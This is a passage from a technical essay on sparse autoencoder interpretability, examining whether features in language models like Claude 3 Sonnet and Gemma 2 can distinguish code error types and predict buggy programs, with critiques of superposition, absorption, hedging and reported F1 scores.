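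Error types probably don't have random directions relative to one another. Claude 3 Sonnet's broad code error feature suggests that they share a component, which we can call *s*. Suppose the directions for `NameError` and `TypeError` are

$$d_N = \sqrt{0.8}\,s + \sqrt{0.2}\,u_N, \qquad d_T = \sqrt{0.8}\,s + \sqrt{0.2}\,u_T$$

where *s*, $u_N$ and $u_T$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.8. A `NameError` gives a reading of 1 on its own direction and 0.8 on the direction for `TypeError`, and noise of 0.16 easily covers the gap. But the part specific to `NameError` has a strength of √0.2 ≈ 0.45 along $u_N$, which is still nearly three standard deviations above the noise.

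How well one can separate the types depends on how one reads them. Suppose that an error is present and is equally likely to be either type. One method calls it a `TypeError` if the reading on $d_T$ is above 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and 1. The other takes both readings and picks the higher one. Much of the noise is the same in both readings and cancels in the comparison. With normally distributed noise, the results are:

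| | 100 other concepts active | 300 other concepts active |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Type-specific part, in standard deviations | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Wrong answers from one reading and a threshold | 26% | 36% |
| Wrong answers from comparing the two readings | 2% | 12% |

The second column uses the upper bound on Sonnet's average number of active features, although Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet's activations. A feature takes one dot product and applies a threshold, so a feature that detects `TypeError` along $d_T$ would make about as many mistakes as the third row shows. It could make fewer if its detection weights subtracted some of the `NameError` direction. The autoencoders used on Sonnet allow this because they learn separate weights for detecting features and for rebuilding activations. A linear probe can learn such a subtraction from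 labelled examples.

These figures could be too pessimistic, because a trained model can arrange its directions better than chance, especially for concepts that often occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent two sets of ten concepts in ten dimensions, with the concepts in each set always appearing together. The directions within each set came out at right angles, so all the interference was between the sets. The figures could also be too optimistic, because real concepts vary in strength, and one concept of strength 10 adds as much noise as a hundred of strength 1.

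Superposition therefore makes single neurons unreliable and similar errors harder to tell apart, but it doesn't by itself erase the distinction between them. In this calculation, the activation still contains the information about the error type, and a suitable readout can recover most of it. The distinction is lost only if the model merges the two types or never represents them with separate directions.

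Overlap also makes it harder to explain what the model does with an error after detecting it. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe interference in a model's weights and consider it a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general rather than on one example. For instance, a weight that seems to link `NameError` to the output "TypeError" might be a side effect of overlap.

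### Are features more specific than neurons?

If superposition spreads concepts across neurons, a good feature should not match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues tested this because their features might only duplicate neurons from earlier layers. For a random subset of features in Sonnet's smallest dictionary, they calculated the correlation between each feature's activity and that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also compared a random set of features with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

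Robert Huben objected in his comments on the study that a correlation of 0.3 is far above chance. When he simulated unrelated features and neurons, even the best match among a very large number of neurons had a correlation below 0.02. He concluded that features are much more closely related to neurons than the researchers implied.

Huben is right about chance, but superposition predicts that each neuron contributes to many concepts, not that features and neurons are unrelated. If a neuron's output were the sum of ten independent, equally variable concepts, its correlation with each would be 1/√10, or about 0.32. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance in the feature, so it would be a poor substitute for the feature.

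A low correlation doesn't show that features are easier to interpret, since neurons could also have clear meanings. Templeton and colleagues therefore compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for features than for neurons. Features also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the 0-to-3 scale for how well the text fits the explanation. These results are averages over all kinds of concepts, so they don't measure the specificity of features for code errors.

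Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that noise or a sparsity penalty during training, rather than a shortage of dimensions, can also make neurons polysemantic.

### How direct is the evidence for superposition?

Most of the evidence from real language models is indirect. It rests mainly on the success of sparse autoencoders at finding directions that people can interpret, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They looked for more direct evidence. In theory, a network that computes with overlapping concepts has to suppress interference while still responding to real signals, so it should be more sensitive to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

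The researchers took activations from 30 short pieces of web text at layer 2 of a model and gradually rotated each one towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. They measured how much the activation at the second-to-last layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect became large beyond a certain angle. For each pair of directions, they found this angle for each direction alone and for a range of mixtures of the two.

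Let *u* and *v* be the two components of a push, each as a fraction of the push that would be enough along that direction alone. The researchers fitted the points at which the effect became large to the curve

$$u^p + v^p = 1$$

When *p* = 2, the curve is part of a circle, and the model is no more sensitive to the two directions than to their mixtures. When *p* is above 2, the curve bulges outward, and a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone. The dividing line is 2 because superposition requires a model to single out more directions than it has dimensions, and a model with *p* = 2 can't do that.

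Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got some of their directions by averaging the difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from an autoencoder's decoder, or from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, differences between randomly paired activations, and the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

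| Directions | Mean *p* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other models, and *p* fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated those directions towards random ones. But the effect is small. At *p* = 2.3, the median for matched prompts, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than it would at *p* = 2. The effect may be small partly because the directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known concepts, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

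The experiment shows that the model treats certain directions specially, but it can't show that these models hold more concepts than dimensions, because it tested only 33 directions of each of the three candidate kinds. Superposition predicts this special treatment, but other theories may predict it too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that the resistance to small pushes might be a general robustness that models learn, or a way of returning activations to a curved surface where they normally lie. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high *p* and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

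None of the directions from matched prompts represented a type of error, though nine represented programming languages. The researchers excluded pairs with a cosine of 0.1 or more, so two error types with a large shared component would not have qualified. If models do correct for interference, later layers may distinguish such types better than expected from the noise calculation, which used plain dot products. Testing this would require a version of the experiment that can handle strongly overlapping directions.

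### Information that single directions may miss

Some researchers doubt that sparse sums of directions are the right way to describe activations. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that activations also encode how concepts combine, in a form that is not a weighted sum. In Claflin's example, "surprise" produces joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". On this view, some of what looks like interference is information about the relationships between concepts.

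This could matter for code because errors are often relationships, such as the mismatch between `rihgt` and the parameter list. But a concept that depends on a combination can still have its own direction. Elhage and colleagues note that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations has to be linear. So an earlier layer could detect the mismatch and store the result as a single direction.

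Claflin tested his proposal on the middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features, then a second network that used those features to predict what the autoencoder had missed. One part of this network added up weighted features, as an ordinary decoder does, and the other multiplied pairs of features. Together, the two parts cut the reconstruction error by 23%, but the additive part supplied 95.5% of the correction.

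Training everything together reduced the error by 41% compared with the autoencoder alone. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its next-token predictions shifted. The additive part reduced this shift by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. He found one unit whose effect on the model's word choice depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027), but he had picked it from 7,500 for its sensitivity to those two properties. These results come from one model and one layer, and they are weak evidence that much information is stored as products of features. Claflin suggests that much larger autoencoders might learn some of what the additive part captured.

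There is better evidence that some concepts take up several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as adding a number of days to a weekday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe similar curved shapes, called manifolds, for colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers moved an activation from the average for one value towards the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly.

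A model may not use the space between the seven weekdays, even if a smooth curve passes through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change, so how smooth the circle looks depends partly on which layer is steered.

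Gupta and colleagues also checked whether positions between days on the circle represent times of day. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event.

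Unlike the days of the week, exception types have no natural order, and nothing lies halfway between a `NameError` and a `ZeroDivisionError`. If even weekdays behave like separate states, exception types probably do too. They could still share a few dimensions, as the seven days do, and then their directions would overlap like those in the pentagon.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent such a group. Each feature can cover one region of the shape, or a small set of features can be active across the whole shape and reconstruct it together. For exceptions, the first arrangement could give each type its own feature. In the second, the type would depend on the relative strengths of several features, none of which stood for any one exception. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, the second arrangement emerged when about four features were active per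 input. With many more active, redundant features fired together and each became less specific. On real language models, Bhalla and colleagues found a fragmented mixture of the two arrangements. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct every exception type accurately without having a feature that a researcher could label `NameError`.

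## Why might an autoencoder learn one broad error feature, many narrow ones, or none?

Even if a language model represents every exception with its own direction, an autoencoder trained on that model may not learn a separate feature for each one. The autoencoder has a limited number of features, and training uses them for whatever lowers the loss most. This favors a broad concept like "error in code", which occurs whenever any type of error it covers occurs.

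### How common does an error have to be?

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To learn what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they studied 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model a phrase ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then described those features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The standard was fairly lenient, in that a feature for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count as a Feynman feature.

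Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often its name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. A concept became more likely than not to have one when that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which are those that fire at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in Sonnet's dictionary | Dead | Live | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
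|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

Suppose, for illustration, that `NameError` appears once in 500,000 tokens, `ZeroDivisionError` once in 2 million, and `UnboundLocalError` once in 50 million. Python raises the last one when a function uses a local variable before giving it a value. Under the rule, `NameError` would probably have a feature in all three dictionaries, `ZeroDivisionError` only in the two larger ones, and `UnboundLocalError` in none. A dictionary would need about 50 million live features to have an even chance of including one for `UnboundLocalError`, or more than 140 million features in total if 65% of the total were dead. The training data might have to grow in proportion.

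Many public dictionaries are much smaller. If the rule also holds for other models, which Templeton and colleagues did not test, an exception would have to appear about once in 131,000 tokens to get its own feature in a dictionary with 131,072 live features. None of the three invented exceptions is that common.

The rule may not apply to bugs, because the researchers measured it on concepts that a single word expresses unambiguously. They counted each name by searching for it between two spaces. Even for exceptions, this would miss cases, since Python code often has a colon right after `ZeroDivisionError`. More importantly, most faulty code doesn't contain the name of its error. The misspelt `add` function doesn't include the word `NameError`, and a division by a variable that happens to be zero looks like any other division. The rule is therefore a better guide to features for error reports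 than to features for faulty code, because a text search can't measure how often faulty code occurs.

A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similarly, "error in code" and "division" could together specify a division by zero.

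Some features counted as dead may only be rare. A feature that fires independently about once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of staying silent throughout a sample of 10 million. Counts of dead features are also hard to compare between dictionaries when the sample sizes differ. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) present 256 autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*. They counted a feature as inactive if it didn't fire in 100,000 tokens. They considered about 10% inactive features satisfactory and noted that inactive features include very rare ones as well as training failures.

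### What happens to a broad error feature in a larger dictionary?

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A San Francisco feature in Sonnet's smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones miss. Sonnet's two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, and the smallest has nothing similar in that area. In a dictionary of 128,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found one that fires only on Brexit. The closest feature in the smaller dictionaries covers historical movements in general.

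A broad error feature could also split, but not necessarily by exception type. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. Both splits follow visible differences in the text. An error feature might similarly split into Python errors and C errors, or into tracebacks and faulty lines, before it separates `NameError` from `TypeError`. Almost every line of a program shows which language it is in, while the type of error may depend on a single name.

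In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature contained information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered the concept, and the combined dictionary represented it twice. Features tended to improve the reconstruction if their cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and to worsen it otherwise.

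Some features in the larger dictionaries each closely resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can represent a blue square using two features. A larger dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, can represent it using only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine features, although they add no information.

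With four programming languages and five types of error, an autoencoder could learn 9 separate features, one for each language and one for each error type, or 20 combined features, one for each pairing of language and error. If it learned the combined features, division by zero would have a different feature in each language. Each of these could have perfect precision but would miss every division by zero in the other three languages.

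Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of an existing one, to see whether its features break down further. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The researchers concluded that no dictionary size gives a natural set of basic units, and advise choosing a size that suits the task. Anyone looking for features for exception types would have to try several sizes, and the best size for exceptions might not suit other concepts.

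### Why a general error feature can miss a division by zero

Splitting can also leave gaps in the broad feature, which may stop firing on a special case because a narrower feature already includes the broad feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens when one concept always comes with another, as division by zero does with an error in code.

Let *g* be the model's direction for "error in code" and *z* the direction for whatever is specific to division by zero. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A misspelt name gives the activation *g* (leaving out its own specific part), and a division by zero gives *g* + *z*. An autoencoder with two features can represent this in two ways:

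| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection weights of the general feature | *g* | *g* − *z* |
| Direction of the general feature | *g* | *g* |
| Detection weights of the narrow feature | *z* | *z* |
| Direction of the narrow feature | *z* | *g* + *z* |
| Strength of the general feature on a misspelt name | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of the general feature on a division by zero | 1 | 0 |
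| Strength of the narrow feature on a division by zero | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of a division by zero | *g* + *z* | *g* + *z* |
| Sparsity penalty on a division by zero, divided by λ | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption has a lower penalty. Its penalty is 1.41 because Templeton and colleagues' loss multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, and *g* + *z* has length √2. Chanin and colleagues' proof uses a simpler penalty that ignores length, so absorption lowers it from 2 to 1.

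Training can reach this solution gradually. Let δ run from 0 for separate features to 1 for full absorption, with detection weights *g* − δ*z* for the general feature and direction *z* + δ*g* for the narrow one. The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, and the penalty on a division by zero is

$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right]$$

This falls steadily from 2λ to 1.41λ as δ rises, so every step towards absorption lowers the loss. The total reduction is small if divisions by zero are rare, but in this simple case absorption doesn't increase the reconstruction error.

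Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a toy experiment with four concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept could occur only together with another, absorption appeared in those two and did not affect the other features.

Absorption became partial in a further experiment where the general concept varied slightly in strength. The general feature fired at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, but did not fire when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption also occurred when the narrow concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time. Code errors may be closer to this case, because a program without a fault can mention `ZeroDivisionError` to catch it.

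The researchers looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, because these have clear right answers. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word, but a feature for the word "short" does. Switching off the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature active on that word. After the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the feature had been supplying the first letter.

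Chanin and colleagues then measured an absorption rate, the share of words correctly classified by a linear probe for first letters on which no first-letter feature fired and one other feature clearly supplied the letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries and followed no obvious pattern across layers. It is probably an underestimate, since it excludes cases where the general feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

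If errors behave like first letters, a general error feature could have high precision and still miss the common errors that have their own features. Someone monitoring only the general feature would miss a division by zero, although the narrow feature for that error would detect it. Turning up the narrow feature would push the model towards errors in general as well as division by zero, because its direction contains both. An experimenter could then mistake the general effect for a specific one.

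The code error feature in Sonnet's smallest dictionary fired on `1 / 0`, so absorption was at most partial there. That dictionary may have no separate feature for division by zero. The larger dictionaries are more likely to have one, and in those a general error feature could fail to fire on division by zero.

Sparsity affects the balance between precision and recall even without clear absorption. In the public Gemma dictionaries, first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall when few features were active per token, and the opposite when many were. The cleanest first-letter features came from dictionaries with about 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the model, and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as ideal values, because the results also differed by letter.

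### What happens if the dictionary is too small?

Absorption requires the dictionary to have a feature for each concept. If it has room for only one feature, that feature may mix the two concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this problem, which comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the autoencoder has a single feature, a quarter of the activations contain an error in code, and a fifth of those errors are divisions by zero. If the feature's direction is *g*, it reconstructs the general part perfectly but misses *z* on the 5% of activations that contain a division by zero, so the average squared error is 0.050. Tilting the direction slightly towards *z* makes the reconstruction a little worse for other errors but much better for divisions by zero. If the feature uses the same direction to detect and reconstruct,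 the best direction is proportional to *g* + 0.24*z*, which reduces the average squared error to 0.038.

Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on this set-up and found about the same proportion, as the narrow concept contributed roughly a quarter as much as the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty did not fix this, because adding some of *z* doesn't make the feature fire more often. The resulting "error" feature would respond more strongly to divisions by zero than to other errors, only because the autoencoder lacks a second feature.

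Hedging can also occur when neither concept includes the other. When two concepts tended to occur together, the feature for one contained some of the other unless the sparsity penalty was strong enough. When they tended to exclude each other, the feature contained a negative amount of the other concept, and a stronger penalty didn't help. Exception types could be correlated in either direction, so a `NameError` feature in an undersized dictionary might contain a positive or negative amount of `TypeError`.

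To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained autoencoder and continued the training. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift along the new one's. They subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with the same measurement for an autoencoder that had the same extra training but no new features. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was strongest in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features and fell as dictionary size grew, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

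In one of their examples from code, they added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most along the new feature's direction was one for `rel`, an HTML attribute that links stylesheets and other files. Before the addition, the `rel` feature seems to have partly represented stylesheets, the attribute's most common use. A general error feature could also partly represent a common exception.

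Sonnet's smallest dictionary has 16 times as many features as the largest one in this experiment, so hedging may be weaker there, though Sonnet is also a larger model and may represent more concepts. Changing the dictionary size does not solve both problems, because a larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

### Would a second autoencoder find the same error features?

Training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called a seed. Robert Huben suspected that the seed might determine whether an autoencoder finds an important feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features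 also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several kinds of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity.

*Llama Scope* seems more encouraging, but its test is weaker. The paper matched each feature of a TopK dictionary with the most similar one in a ReLU dictionary, and found the pairs far more alike than in random dictionaries. However, two features can be much more similar than chance and still respond to different concepts. For example, features for `NameError` and `TypeError` would be similar if the two errors share a large component.

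Some features are more stable across training runs than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information useful for reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns, such as particular strings. A feature for the word `UnboundLocalError` would fit that description. A broad error feature is more likely to be stable because it fires more often and, as steering Sonnet showed, affects the output.

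Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features together cover a small set of dimensions that recurs from one run to the next, although each run divides it into features differently. If exception types share a few dimensions, one run could produce a clean `NameError` feature, while another could produce two features that each respond to a mixture of exceptions. Either set of features would contain the information needed to distinguish the types. Anyone who finds a feature for one exception should therefore check whether it reappears with another seed before concluding that the model itself represents that exception as a unit.

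### How far do the remedies work?

A larger dictionary captures rarer concepts and reduces hedging, but the extra features can create new problems. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. They replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions to measure how much of its performance remained. On the outputs of the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, the larger dictionaries gave less stable results at the same sparsity. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test this.

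#### Organising features from general to specific

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption by making the general features work without the specific ones. The dictionary has several nested levels, for example the first 128 features, the first 512, and so on up to the full set. Each level has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the results:

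$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that level. In the standard version every weight is 1.

Suppose the general error feature is among the first 128 features and the one for division by zero is not. If the general feature does not fire on a division by zero, the first level misses *g* as well as *z*, so absorption raises its squared error from 1 to 2. But the first level is in effect a very small dictionary, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues showed that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging.

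Absorption subtracts some of *z* from the general feature's detection weights, and hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner levels less weight so that the two effects would partly cancel. In a toy model with one general concept and three special cases, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features.

They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B, with five levels and ten seeds per setting. The best compromise was to give each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat both the standard Matryoshka version and an ordinary autoencoder on several tests, including Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures how well features separate related classes. But scores on another test that should measure much the same thing were better with higher inner weights, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also don't expect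 one set of weights to suit every concept, so a setting that balances the features for first letters might still leave a gap in the feature for code errors.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, covers other designs that organise features. One uses gates between parent and child features. Such a gate could let a feature for division by zero fire only when the general error feature also fires. But the designer would still be relying on training to link the two concepts.

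Another approach improves how the autoencoder selects active features. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an ordinary encoder can miss the best sparse combination of features for a given activation. Searching for a better combination for each activation could help separate two exceptions with similar directions, because the search can compare candidate combinations directly. It would not undo absorption, since the absorbed solution is also the sparser one.

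#### Training on code and on rare errors

The frequency rule suggests that a dictionary trained only on code could represent a rare error with fewer features. Suppose code makes up 5% of a general dataset and contains every instance of an error that appears once in 50 million tokens. In the code alone, the error appears once in 2.5 million tokens, so the dictionary would need about 2.5 million live features, instead of 50 million, to have a 50% chance of including one for the error. The chess autoencoder that one of Huben's commenters described suggests that a dictionary can be concentrated on one domain in this way.

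This calculation assumes that the relevant frequency is the one in the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether that or the frequency in the language model's own training data mattered, because the two datasets were very similar. If the language model saw an exception too rarely to represent it, a code dictionary could not recover it. Finished programs also contain few obvious faults, so a useful dataset would need tracebacks, bug reports and failed versions of programs. He, Wang and colleagues instead trained the Qwen3 autoencoders on educational web pages, which probably contain few of these.

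A dictionary can also focus on rare concepts within a domain. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that two techniques by Muhamed and colleagues improve access to these concepts. One selects training texts related to the rare concept, and the other, tilted risk, gives more weight to examples with a high loss. Applying the first technique to code errors would require deciding in advance which errors to collect. The autoencoder would still learn without labels, but its features would partly reflect that choice, so counting them would be a poor way to tell how many types of error the model distinguishes by itself.

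Group Bias Adaptation, a method from 2026, instead adjusts groups of features to fire at different target frequencies, from common to rare. In an experiment on artificial data with 128 known concepts, it recovered all 128 when the target frequencies covered the true ones, but only five (3.9%) when they did not. A TopK autoencoder in the same experiment recovered 98.4% with 20 active features per input and 23.4% with 50. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that these figures show how sensitive the methods are to their settings, not which works best on language models. For bugs that are never named in the text, the right target frequencies are unknown.

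## How well do features tell buggy code from correct code?

Whether features can separate buggy code from correct code is a more basic question than whether they can separate one exception from another. Researchers have looked for a difference between buggy and correct code before a model writes a program, while it writes one, and after a finished program is in the prompt. The timing limits what a feature could be detecting.

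### Predicting failure before the first line

Tahimic and Cheng looked for signs of failure in Gemma 2 2B before it had written any code. They used MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of 1,000 short programming tasks. One task is to find the path with the smallest total through a grid of numbers. Each prompt gave a task, three test cases and the comment `# Solution:`, and the model wrote a program. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. The researchers used half of the tasks to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest to measure results.

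Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the last token of the prompt, using autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. Earlier research had suggested that tokens at the end of an instruction contain information about the whole question. The model hasn't written any code at that point, so these features can only predict failure and can't represent a particular bug. They also don't compare their features with a simple measure of difficulty, such as the length of the task.

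They first removed features that fire on more than 2% of a sample of general text. They then searched all 26 layers using two scores. To find features that predict failure, they used a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{inc}} - \mu_{\text{cor}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{inc}}^2/N_{\text{inc}} + \sigma_{\text{cor}}^2/N_{\text{cor}}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength when it fires, and *N* is the number of tasks. The subscripts distinguish tasks the model got wrong from those it got right. A high *t* means the feature fires more strongly before failures, by more than its usual variation would explain. Reversing the numerator gives the score for a feature that predicts success.

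To find features for steering, they used a separation score, which is the share of one group on which the feature fires minus the share of the other. A feature that fires on 60% of the tasks the model solves and 38% of those it fails has a score of 0.22. The search produced four features:

| Feature | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts an incorrect program | 19 | *t* = 5.68 |
| Predicts a correct program | 16 | *t* = 5.09 |
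| Steers towards correct programs | 16 | separation 0.221 |
| Steers towards incorrect programs | 25 | separation 0.201 |

The features that predict failure are different autoencoder units from those used for steering, so the steering results don't show that the model uses the predictive features.

### Is an F1 of 0.82 better than always answering "incorrect"?

The feature that predicts incorrect programs reached an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng describe it as a reliable error detector. However, the model solved only 29.9% of the tasks. Since it failed the other 70.1%, someone who answered "incorrect" every time would get an F1 of 0.824. The same check applies to their other results:

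| Feature and model | Share of tasks in the target class | Reported F1 | F1 for always naming the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" feature, base model | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| "Incorrect" feature, instruction-tuned model | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| "Correct" feature, base model | 29.9% | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The instruction-tuned model is Gemma 2 2B trained further to follow requests. Tahimic and Cheng treat an F1 above 0.75 as reliable and conclude that error detection still works after this training. But a detector that always answers "incorrect" also scores above 0.75 whenever the model fails more than 60% of the tasks.

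The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the underlying counts. They fit a test set of 388 tasks, of which the base model failed 272 and solved 116. The "incorrect" feature has a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.703, and the "correct" feature has a recall of 0.828 and a precision of 0.362. This gives:

| | Model failed (272) | Model succeeded (116) |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" feature above its threshold | 268 | 113 |
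| "Incorrect" feature below its threshold | 4 | 3 |
| "Correct" feature above its threshold | 169 | 96 |
| "Correct" feature below its threshold | 103 | 20 |

The "incorrect" feature flagged 381 of the 388 tasks, and the model failed four of the remaining seven. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using the feature to flag programs for a developer to review, but at this threshold the developer would have to review nearly all of them.

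The feature carries some information about failures, since its AUROC is about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A higher threshold would make use of that information but miss more failures.

Tahimic and Cheng conclude from the gap between 0.821 and 0.504 that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code. However, the two features have similar AUROCs, so the gap comes mostly from the share of tasks in each class. At the chosen thresholds, the "correct" feature is the better predictor of failure. The model failed 103 (84%) of the 123 tasks on which this feature was below its threshold, compared with 70% of all tasks.

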